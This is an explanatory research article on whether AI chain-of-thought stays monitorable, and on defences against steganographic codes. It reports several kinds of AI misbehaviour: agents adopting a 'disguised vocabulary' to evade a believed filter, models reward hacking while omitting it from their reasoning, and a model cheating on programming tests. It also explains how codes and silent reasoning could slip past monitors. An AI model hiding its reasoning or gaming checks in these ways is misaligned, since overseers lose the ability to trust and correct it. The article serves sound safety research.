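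Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 doesn't list a paraphrase-and-retrain test either. It reports slightly more illegible and unfaithful reasoning than in Claude Opus 5, but less than in Mythos 5. The strongest published evidence that a Claude model doesn't depend on hidden wording therefore comes from a model whose reasoning was consistently readable. For the models with stranger reasoning text, the June and September cards describe the text but report no test of the effect of rewording it.

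### Strange wording in real reasoning

Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Mythos 5 and found that long stretches of reasoning became illegible in a few kinds of task. The worst case was a card puzzle, where the model began in ordinary language and gradually moved to long hyphenated strings of card names, arrows, invented terms and skull emojis. It typically returned to more normal writing just before it used a tool or replied to a person.

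This text is as ambiguous as the passage from OpenAI's o3 that Anwar and colleagues reproduce. The harmless explanation is that training doesn't correct verbal habits that do no damage. Parts of the card transcript fit this well, such as a long scream in capital letters and a German swear word, neither of which seems likely to help with a card game.

The more worrying explanation is that the odd text is a private shorthand that the model reads better than anyone else can. The same transcript offers some support for this. Most of it refers to particular cards and moves, the arrows seem to show what depends on what, and the skulls seem to mark dead ends. The model also returned to normal writing, which suggests that it hadn't simply lost the ability to write clearly.

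Translating the odd passages into plain language and checking whether the model still solves the puzzle from there could help separate the two explanations. If it does, the odd wording was probably unnecessary. If it doesn't, the translation might have removed a useful shorthand or just confused the model, as the division into blocks did. Either way, an overseer can see which passages to distrust, which wouldn't be true of a well-hidden code.

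In one case the motive for a change of wording was much clearer. Anthropic reports that a faulty setup put several Mythos 5 agents solving mathematics problems in the same workspace, where they began shutting down one another's processes. Some agents mistakenly believed that a filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords and shutting them down, so they decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Anthropic saw this only once. The case shows that a model may try to change its wording when it believes something is reading its reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model can reason well in the disguised wording.

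## How much reasoning bypasses the text altogether?

Rewording a model's reasoning can show only whether the model depends on something it wrote. Suppose a coding agent decides, while reading its instructions, to leave a small flaw in a program. It writes "I'll add a check for empty files" and then adds a flawed check. If it would have written the same sentence whatever it had decided, the sentence carries no hidden information. A paraphraser has nothing to remove, and the steganographic gap is zero because the text helps the agent no more than it would help a trusted model. But an overseer who took the sentence to be all of the agent's reasoning would miss the decision to leave the flaw.

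The text can also give a reason that had no influence on the decision. A model could reject a loan applicant because of nationality and then justify the rejection with accurate statements about the applicant's debts.

A text-only bottleneck doesn't prevent either case. It constrains only reasoning that needs more serial steps than the model's fixed depth allows at each token, and a simple decision may need just a few. The agent doesn't have to store such a decision, because its instructions stay in the context and it can make the decision again at every token. Under a strict bottleneck, a fresh instance loses the instructions, but it can still reason about the text it receives without writing that reasoning down, within the limits of its depth.

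How far an overseer can rely on the text therefore depends on how hard a problem the model can solve without writing anything down.

### Problems measured in minutes of human work

To measure how much a model can reason without writing out its steps, researchers switch off the chain of thought and require an immediate answer to each problem. They rate each problem's difficulty by how long people take to solve it. They often summarize the results as a time horizon, which is the human solving time at which the model succeeds on half the problems.

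Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of problems that take a person ten minutes, 50% of those that take 40 minutes and 20% of those that take 160 minutes. Its time horizon is 40 minutes, but it still solves one in five of the 160-minute problems.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on competition mathematics. In December 2026, it reported 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, compared with at most 6 for the models it had tested before. These times are estimates of how long a strong student would need, as 凤凰网科技 explains, not how long the models took.

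These figures also don't mean that Astra carried out as many serial steps as a student would in 40 minutes. Students spend much of that time on slow arithmetic, false starts and trying to remember theorems. A model can recall a theorem at once and can try several approaches in parallel in its activations. If OpenAI's chief scientist is right that the depth of its frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, extra depth is unlikely to explain most of a nearly sevenfold increase. Astra probably makes much better use of the depth it has.

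A model that normally writes out its reasoning may do badly without it just because it lacks practice. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) therefore recommends that companies fine-tune models substantially on similar tasks before measuring how well they perform without written reasoning. It also suggests focusing on the abilities that would be most dangerous, such as undermining oversight. Scores on competition mathematics are only indirect evidence about those abilities.

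Tests that require an immediate answer may also underestimate what a model can do when it is free to write. Some of Karpov's models couldn't solve certain problems by answering directly but solved them after writing 400 full stops, so even a long and entirely irrelevant chain of thought could help a model reason.

Models would normally get better at solving problems without written reasoning as they improve overall, so a rise in this unwritten ability doesn't by itself show that text has become less important. Redwood Research proposes comparing unwritten ability with overall ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Suppose a 10-point gain in overall ability has usually come with a 5-point gain in unwritten ability. A new design that gained 10 points overall and 9 without writing would have moved an unusual amount of reasoning out of the text.

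### Better prediction, better mental arithmetic

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well one can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Pachocki and colleagues (November 2026) studied how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect two proxies for the monitorability of a chain of thought. These are a model's ability to solve problems without a chain of thought and its ability to control what its reasoning text shows, called controllability.

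Researchers found that unwritten reasoning improves as a base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model needs an average of 2.5 bits per token to encode such text, its perplexity is 2^2.5, or about 5.7, as if it were choosing among 5.7 equally likely tokens each time. At 2.3 bits, the perplexity is about 4.9.

Language models probably learn to answer without written reasoning partly because people often write down results without the working. To predict the number after "the total comes to", a model has to do the addition in its activations, because the text contains no steps. Training that improves such predictions also gives the model practice at calculating without writing out the steps.

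draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and the unwritten ability of the models that developers make from it. A correlation across models can't fully separate better prediction from other things that tend to come with it, such as size. But the proposed mechanism is plausible, and the practical conclusion is the same if developers lower perplexity mainly by building larger models.

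OpenAI's published perplexity figures may explain why the change came when it did. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and from models that reason in text. The base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was very large.

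So for nearly three years, most of OpenAI's progress came from a method that put more reasoning into text. Since then, its base models have also been improving in the way associated with unwritten reasoning. The figures are weakened by the small amount of test text, which OpenAI acknowledges, and because perplexities aren't directly comparable between models that tokenize text differently. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts it.

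Pachocki and colleagues call both of their measures imperfect proxies. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and one that can change its reasoning text on request may never do so otherwise. But they conclude that the chain of thought will become less useful for monitoring models as developers scale them up.

### A word is a narrow passage

Pachocki and colleagues also found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning. Safety researchers worry most about designs that feed activations back into earlier layers. In an ordinary transformer, information can return to those layers only through a written token.

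A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces each token, while a latent-reasoning model can run many rounds of computation without producing a token.

The table compares them for a model with 32 layers, a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens and activations of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits. The looped version runs all its layers four times for each token, and the latent version takes 100 steps without writing any text.

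| Design | What returns to the first layer | Most it could hold | Longest run of layers without readable text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary transformer | A written token | 17 bits | 32 |
| Looped transformer | Activations, three times per token, then a written token | 65,536 bits each time | 128 |
| Latent reasoning | Activations after every step | 65,536 bits each time | 3,200 |

On these figures, a set of activations can hold nearly 4,000 times as much information as a token. The practical difference is smaller, because many of the numbers in the activations are closely related and small changes in them may have no effect. But even if only 1% of the capacity were usable, it would hold about 655 bits, as much as about 260 tokens of ordinary writing at Llama's rate of 2.5 bits of entropy per token.

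The difference matters little for a computation with a small state. In the game with five cups, the ball's position takes 2.32 bits, which easily fits in one token. In chess, each of the 64 squares is either empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so a simple record of a position takes up to 237 bits. That needs at least 14 tokens even if the model can use its whole vocabulary freely, and about 95 at Llama's rate. A model that has to write its reasoning might use most of its text to record positions, while a latent-reasoning model could in principle pass on a whole position, and several alternatives to it, in one step.

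Looping multiplies the available depth by a fixed number, while latent reasoning lets depth grow with every step. Written reasoning also adds depth this way, but latent reasoning leaves no text to read.

Rewriting and capacity limits don't help with reasoning that bypasses the text, because a paraphraser can change only the text. Depth calculations count the extra steps, but they can miss communication between agents. Redwood Research points out that agents could exchange a worrying amount of information by sharing stored activations in ways that add very little depth.

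News reports in September 2026 described GPT-6 Astra as a looped transformer. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) treats this as a rumour and questions whether looping has much to do with hidden reasoning. The factor-of-two figure also limits how much looping is possible. A model whose total depth is at most twice GPT-4's could rerun some of its layers, but it couldn't do anything like the 100 latent steps in the table.

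Whatever the cause, safety researchers say that Astra reasons less in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that, Constantin notes, had asked developers to report such changes.

### Keeping a thought out of the text

A model that could plan silently may still reveal its plan if it tends to write down whatever it is working on. To hide its reasoning reliably, it also needs enough control over its text to leave out the revealing parts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accordingly reports tests of monitorability under ordinary and adversarial conditions, and includes controllability in the adversarial tests.

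In March 2026, models appeared to have little control over their reasoning text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a set of more than 13,000 tasks, each of which combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as to avoid certain relevant words, write only in lowercase or end every sentence with a given word. The 13 models OpenAI tested followed these instructions in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then continued to break it.

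Larger models had somewhat more control, and models that reasoned for longer had less. When researchers trained OLMo, a small open model, with reinforcement learning on mathematics, its score fell by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. An automated search found prompts that raised scores further, but the gains mostly didn't carry over to new kinds of instruction.

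OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at that point, but that nobody understood why it was low or knew whether it would stay low. It also warned that following an instruction is only an indirect measure of the real worry, that a model might hide its reasoning for its own purposes.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was already an exception. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that it has stronger control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody noticed when it came out because OpenAI's test didn't exist yet. Newer models have gained control too. Claude Mythos 5 scored 64% in the AISI tests, about twice Claude Opus 4.8's score but below the earlier Mythos Preview's. The AISI tests used different tasks from OpenAI's, so their scores aren't comparable with OpenAI's 15.4%.

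Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability, which seems to contradict the result for OLMo. The effect may depend on what the training rewards. A small model trained only on mathematics gets no reward for following instructions about how it writes. Training on a broader mix of tasks might teach a model to follow instructions more generally, including in its reasoning text.

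In AISI's December tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to fail. If it succeeds 64% of the time in one stretch, and its failures are independent, it will get through ten stretches without failing only about 1% of the time. AISI explicitly told the models what to omit, and gives no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

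Training can remove revealing text even if nobody asks a model to leave it out. Cheng quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run in which the reward depended partly on the reasoning text. The researchers were looking for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. The share of hacks missing from the model's reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. In a comparable run where the reward didn't depend on the reasoning text, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often.

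The run is small and wasn't part of any model Google released, but the comparison is good evidence that the pressure on the text caused the model to write less about its hacking. The model could do this and keep hacking without using a code.

A model can also write less reasoning, which takes no fine control. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after they were told about a monitor. Some models seem to consider that they might be watched even when no one tells them. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one test that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it in 96% of runs in a pre-release test.

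### Where writing is still necessary

An ordinary transformer still has to write out text to complete the longest serial computations. AISI therefore considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found that longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. When OpenAI's agents tried to change their own records or weaken the monitoring of internal work, their reasoning still clearly showed the attempt.

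But models now need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks. Another increase as large as Astra's would take AISI's figure from 40 minutes to about four and a half hours, although two data points are too few to predict such an increase. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI sees no sign that this will reverse by itself, but developers may be able to counteract it with training that makes reasoning more informative, as Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose in *Monitorability Is Trainable*.

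How worrying these measurements are depends on which dangerous acts require long reasoning. Planning sabotage across a large program while anticipating what reviewers will check probably does. But some long tasks can be done as a series of short ones. An agent that can see the files it has already changed may need little written reasoning to choose the next change, because the files record its progress. An overseer can read those files too, but they don't contain the agent's reasons for the changes.

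A time horizon also makes a poor safety threshold, because success falls off gradually as tasks get longer. In the earlier invented example, the odds of success are inversely proportional to the length of the task: four to one at 10 minutes, even at 40 minutes and one to four at 160 minutes. If that pattern continued, the model's success rate would fall to 1% only on problems that take a person about 66 hours. An overseer who wanted to rule out silent planning with 99% confidence could therefore do so only for plans that would take a person at least 66 hours, roughly a hundred times the model's 40-minute time horizon.

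## Which other defences narrow the channel, and at what cost?

An overseer can't paraphrase reasoning that a model never wrote down. When the reasoning does go through the text, plain paraphrasing can disrupt many codes in formatting and wording, but it left both meaning-based loan codes almost intact. An overseer can also process the finished text in other ways, or the developer can change the training to make the model less likely to use a code.

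### A paraphraser that translates

Roger and Greenblatt wanted their paraphraser to destroy hidden information, whereas Anwar and colleagues trained one to reveal it. They used the coin-flip model with four codewords, and their trusted model was again the one trained without codewords.

A paraphraser can shrink the steganographic gap by helping the trusted model or by ruining the text for the suspected one. The researchers wanted it to do only the first, so they set its reward to the negative of the gap and subtracted a point whenever the suspected model solved a puzzle with the original text but failed with the paraphrase. The table shows the calculation for a puzzle that neither model can solve without the text.

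| What the paraphrase does | Suspected model | Trusted model | Reward from the gap | Penalty | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps the code | Right | Wrong | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Destroys the information | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Translates the code | Right | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Destroying the information earns no more than leaving it alone, so the paraphraser can improve its score only by translating.

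With the trained paraphraser, the suspected model still gained 51 points from the text, while the trusted model's gain rose from 3.5 points to 48. The normalised gap between them fell from 0.93 to 0.06. Another paraphraser was told that the text might contain codewords and that it should remove them, but it was trained without the reward for closing the gap. With that paraphraser, the gap was still 0.91.

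The suspected model can still use everything in the translated text, and now the trusted reader can too. That suits an overseer who wants to monitor the reasoning without making the model worse at its task.

The paraphraser has to learn the code, though, which is the opposite of what Roger and Greenblatt wanted from a weak paraphraser. In this test, it started from the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the suspected model. For a frontier model, the overseer would need a trustworthy model capable enough to learn the frontier model's code. Training also requires questions with known answers on which the suspected model already uses the code. If the model used its code only outside tests, the paraphraser would have nothing to learn from.

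The reward also depends only on final answers, so a paraphraser could earn all of it by stating plainly which side the coin ended on and leaving the earlier steps encoded. This hardly matters for coin flips, but an overseer looking for a plan would want the steps. Nobody has tried the method on codes that hide information in formatting or meaning.

### More time for the trusted reader

An overseer can give the trusted model longer to study the text instead of changing it. Anwar and colleagues tested this by appending "Wait" to make two Qwen models of different sizes keep reasoning until they reached a set number of tokens. The extra reasoning shrank the gap for the simpler code, which used only "Sun" and "Moon".

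The readers had instructions to decode any codewords but not to solve the puzzle from scratch. Otherwise, a model with time to write could track the coin by itself, and its score would then not be evidence that it had understood the text.

This code was about as easy to break as a code can be. Two words stood for the two sides of a coin, and the readers knew that codewords might be present. It is much harder to guess which of a thousand ordinary features of a text carries a signal. If the code uses a secure secret key, no practical amount of thinking will help. Extra thinking time therefore helps mainly against codes that leave clues, which may well include those that models pick up by accident.

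For other types of channel, the only evidence comes from the loan summaries. Restating the text helped the trusted model with one formatting code but not with a code based on meaning. The improvement doesn't show that the model had found the signal.

The main drawback is computing time. A reader that writes two tokens for every token it checks could use more computing time than the model it oversees, unless the reader is much smaller. An overseer could check only a sample of the reasoning this way, which would be enough to discover a code in regular use but could miss a rare signal.

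### Training with a weaker partner

A developer can also try to train the model to write reasoning that others can follow. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) have a weaker model write part of each solution during training, with the writer of each word chosen at random. Only the stronger model learns, and it learns from the joint solutions that reach the right answer. In those solutions, the weaker model was usually able to continue the stronger one's reasoning without a mistake that made the answer wrong.

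The researchers tested this on GSM8K with two versions of Llama 2. The stronger one had learned from the dataset to put its calculations in a special notation, which appeared in 99% of its answers, while its partner didn't use the notation. Within 20 updates of training with this partner, the stronger model stopped using the notation altogether, even when it worked alone. When the partner wrote in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, the stronger model also switched from English to that language within 80 updates. After the same training without a partner, it still used the notation in 99% of its answers.

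After those 20 updates, the model's accuracy had fallen from 39% to 33%, compared with 24% for the partner. The partner may not have caused the drop, because accuracy also fell by six points in the run without one. West and colleagues think accuracy fell because their simple training method used only correct solutions, which tend to come from easier problems. They avoided most of the loss by making the model learn from failures too and giving less weight to the partner's words.

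This shows that tandem training can remove visible jargon. West and colleagues didn't test it on hidden codes, but there is reason to expect some effect. Suppose the stronger model stores a bit by choosing between "so" and "thus", but half the time its partner picks the word at random instead. The word is then wrong a quarter of the time, so it can carry at most 0.19 bits rather than one. A model that depended on such a code would often read back the wrong bit and get the answer wrong, so training would favour solutions that didn't depend on it.

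A model could get around this defence by repeating each bit several times. The training also doesn't discourage a code that the model doesn't need for the answer, since the partner can continue equally well from "so" or "thus". It would do little to stop the model from signalling through meaning, such as by which of four good methods it tries first, because a competent partner could continue with any of them. After training, the partner is gone and the stronger model again chooses every word.

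The method could require many more attempts when the reasoning is long. If each word the weaker model wrote had a 1% chance of ruining the solution, a solution containing 100 of its words would succeed 37% of the time. With 1,000 of its words, only about one solution in 23,000 would succeed, leaving the stronger model almost no successful solutions to learn from. The GSM8K problems usually took only two to eight steps. Letting the weaker model take over less often would help, but it would also weaken the pressure on the stronger model to write reasoning that the weaker one can understand.

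The partner model needs to stay fixed, or at least tied to ordinary language. West and colleagues warn that the two models could develop private codes if they learned together.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

Bakker and Anwar reward a model when its reasoning makes its output easier to predict. For each question, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. Apart from an adjustment for the output's length, the reward for one of these pairs is

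log P(output | question, its own reasoning) − log [average of P(output | question, reasoning) over all the chains of thought]

Suppose the model writes four chains of thought. One output has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 20%, 10% and 10% after the other three. The average is 30%, so the reward is log₂(0.8/0.3), or about 1.4 bits. If the output had been 80% likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because its probability would not depend on which reasoning the model had written.

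Averaged over many samples, this estimates the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, given the question. The method therefore partly targets reasoning that bypasses the text, since a model gets no reward if it reaches its answer in its activations and then writes something irrelevant. It also doesn't need a monitor, so the model can't learn to fool a particular one.

However, mutual information doesn't guarantee that anyone else can read the reasoning. The model itself supplies the probabilities in the formula, so a private code can score as high as plain English. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues noted in their earlier paper that a monitor may be unable to extract the information if the model has encoded it steganographically.

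Bakker and Anwar propose penalising the trained model when it responds to a given chain of thought differently from the original model. Suppose the original model accepted half of all loan applications after reasoning that began with "so". If training turned "so" into a signal for acceptance, that share would rise and the penalty would apply. This discourages new codes, but Bakker and Anwar haven't tested it against steganography. The penalty also compares the trained model only with the original. If the original already had a private code, the penalty would help to preserve it, and the reward would encourage the model to use it more.

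The researchers tested whether the method could repair reasoning that had become uninformative. One experiment started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tests without mentioning this in its reasoning.

| Training | Solutions that cheated | Solutions that were correct | Cheating that a monitor caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the new training | 86% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
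| Reward alone | 11% | 21% | 55% | 20% |
| Reward and penalty | 27% | 49% | 37% | 4% |

When training used both the reward and the penalty, the monitor became far more useful, although it still missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining cheating. The model also cheated much less, even though the training didn't reward correct programs. Bakker and Anwar found that the model had mostly gone back to reasoning in ways that already led to correct code. That change was welcome, but it shows that the training can alter what a model does as well as how it reasons. On one safety benchmark, though, monitors became better at predicting unsafe answers while the model gave about as many as before.

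The method can also make reasoning longer. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, to reason more briefly, which made its reasoning less complete and harder to follow, according to a judge model. Their method then recovered 56% of the lost quality on a set of science questions, but added back a fifth of the tokens saved. In another test on ethical judgements, a smaller model's reasoning grew from an average of 33 sentences to 61. Longer text has room for more hidden bits, so this training could raise a text's total hidden capacity even as it makes the visible content more useful.

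After adjusting for length, the training didn't noticeably increase the larger model's ability to control its reasoning text on the science questions. This is reassuring because teaching models to write informatively on demand might also have taught them to withhold information on demand.

### Not penalising what the reasoning says

Bakker and Anwar's reward puts pressure on the reasoning text without penalising any particular content. Penalising particular content is riskier. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought...*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) penalised small models for using certain words that they needed in their reasoning. The models substituted other words and kept reasoning in the same way.

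The model relied on the substitutes. When the researchers altered them in one task, its accuracy fell from 98% to little better than chance. In another task, the model also replaced names that the training had never penalised, so it had learned something more general than a list of replacements.

The overseer in these experiments was a program that searched for exact strings of characters, and a real overseer would be harder to get past. A person or a capable model reading the text could often have noticed the substitution. In one task, the substitution emerged in only one of three main training runs, so it wasn't inevitable. The experiments are good evidence that penalties can push models towards codes, but weaker evidence that those codes would be hard to read.

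The preventive measure is to keep the content of the reasoning out of the reward. This adds nothing to running costs, but developers lose a convenient tool. For example, a company might want to train away offensive or embarrassing passages before customers see them, but it could instead show customers a rewritten version and leave the original alone. Developers will find it harder to resist training on the reasoning when a monitor finds a plan to cheat, because teaching the model to avoid such passages looks like an obvious fix. That fix could go wrong. In Google's small experiment with Gemini, a reward that depended on the reasoning text led the model to mention its cheating less often without cheating less.

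Putting no training pressure on the reasoning text doesn't guarantee that it stays readable. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues found that a model's reasoning can still come to conceal what the model is doing.

### Taking away free choices

None of these methods has been shown to work against a code based on meaning. Zhou and May found that a paraphraser closed much of such a channel when told which kind of encoding to expect. In other work from 2026, having a trusted model make some of the free choices sharply reduced the measured capacity.

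The first approach works only if the overseer knows what to look for, and the overseer of an unfamiliar model may not. The second doesn't require that knowledge, but it gives some of the work to the trusted model. In the earlier example of a loan summary, the slant of five points could carry five bits. If a trusted model decided how to present three of them, only two bits would be left. That would rule out most longer messages, but not a single bit meaning "accept" or "reject".

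Letting a weaker model make the choices does no harm for the random packings in the knapsack problem, but it could ruin a difficult proof if that model chose the method.

### Defences by type of channel

In this table, "measured" means researchers have tested the defence on that type of channel, whether or not it worked. "Argued" means there is a reason to expect some effect but no direct test, and "untested" means there is neither a test nor a strong argument.

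| Defence | Formatting | Wording | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain paraphrasing | Measured: often effective if aggressive | Measured: often effective if aggressive | Measured: little effect on the loan codes |
| Paraphraser trained to close the gap | Untested | Measured: translated simple codewords | Untested |
| More time for the trusted reader | Measured: restating helped with one code | Measured: helped with simple codewords | Measured: restating didn't help with one code |
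| Tandem training | Argued | Argued: tests covered only visible jargon | Untested |
| Rewarding informative reasoning, with a penalty for new meanings | Argued | Argued | Argued |
| Not penalising particular words | Measured: penalties led to such codes | Measured: penalties led to such codes | Untested |
| Paraphraser told which kind of encoding to expect | Untested | Untested | Measured: closed much of the channel |
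| Trusted model makes some of the choices | Argued | Argued | Measured: sharply reduced capacity |
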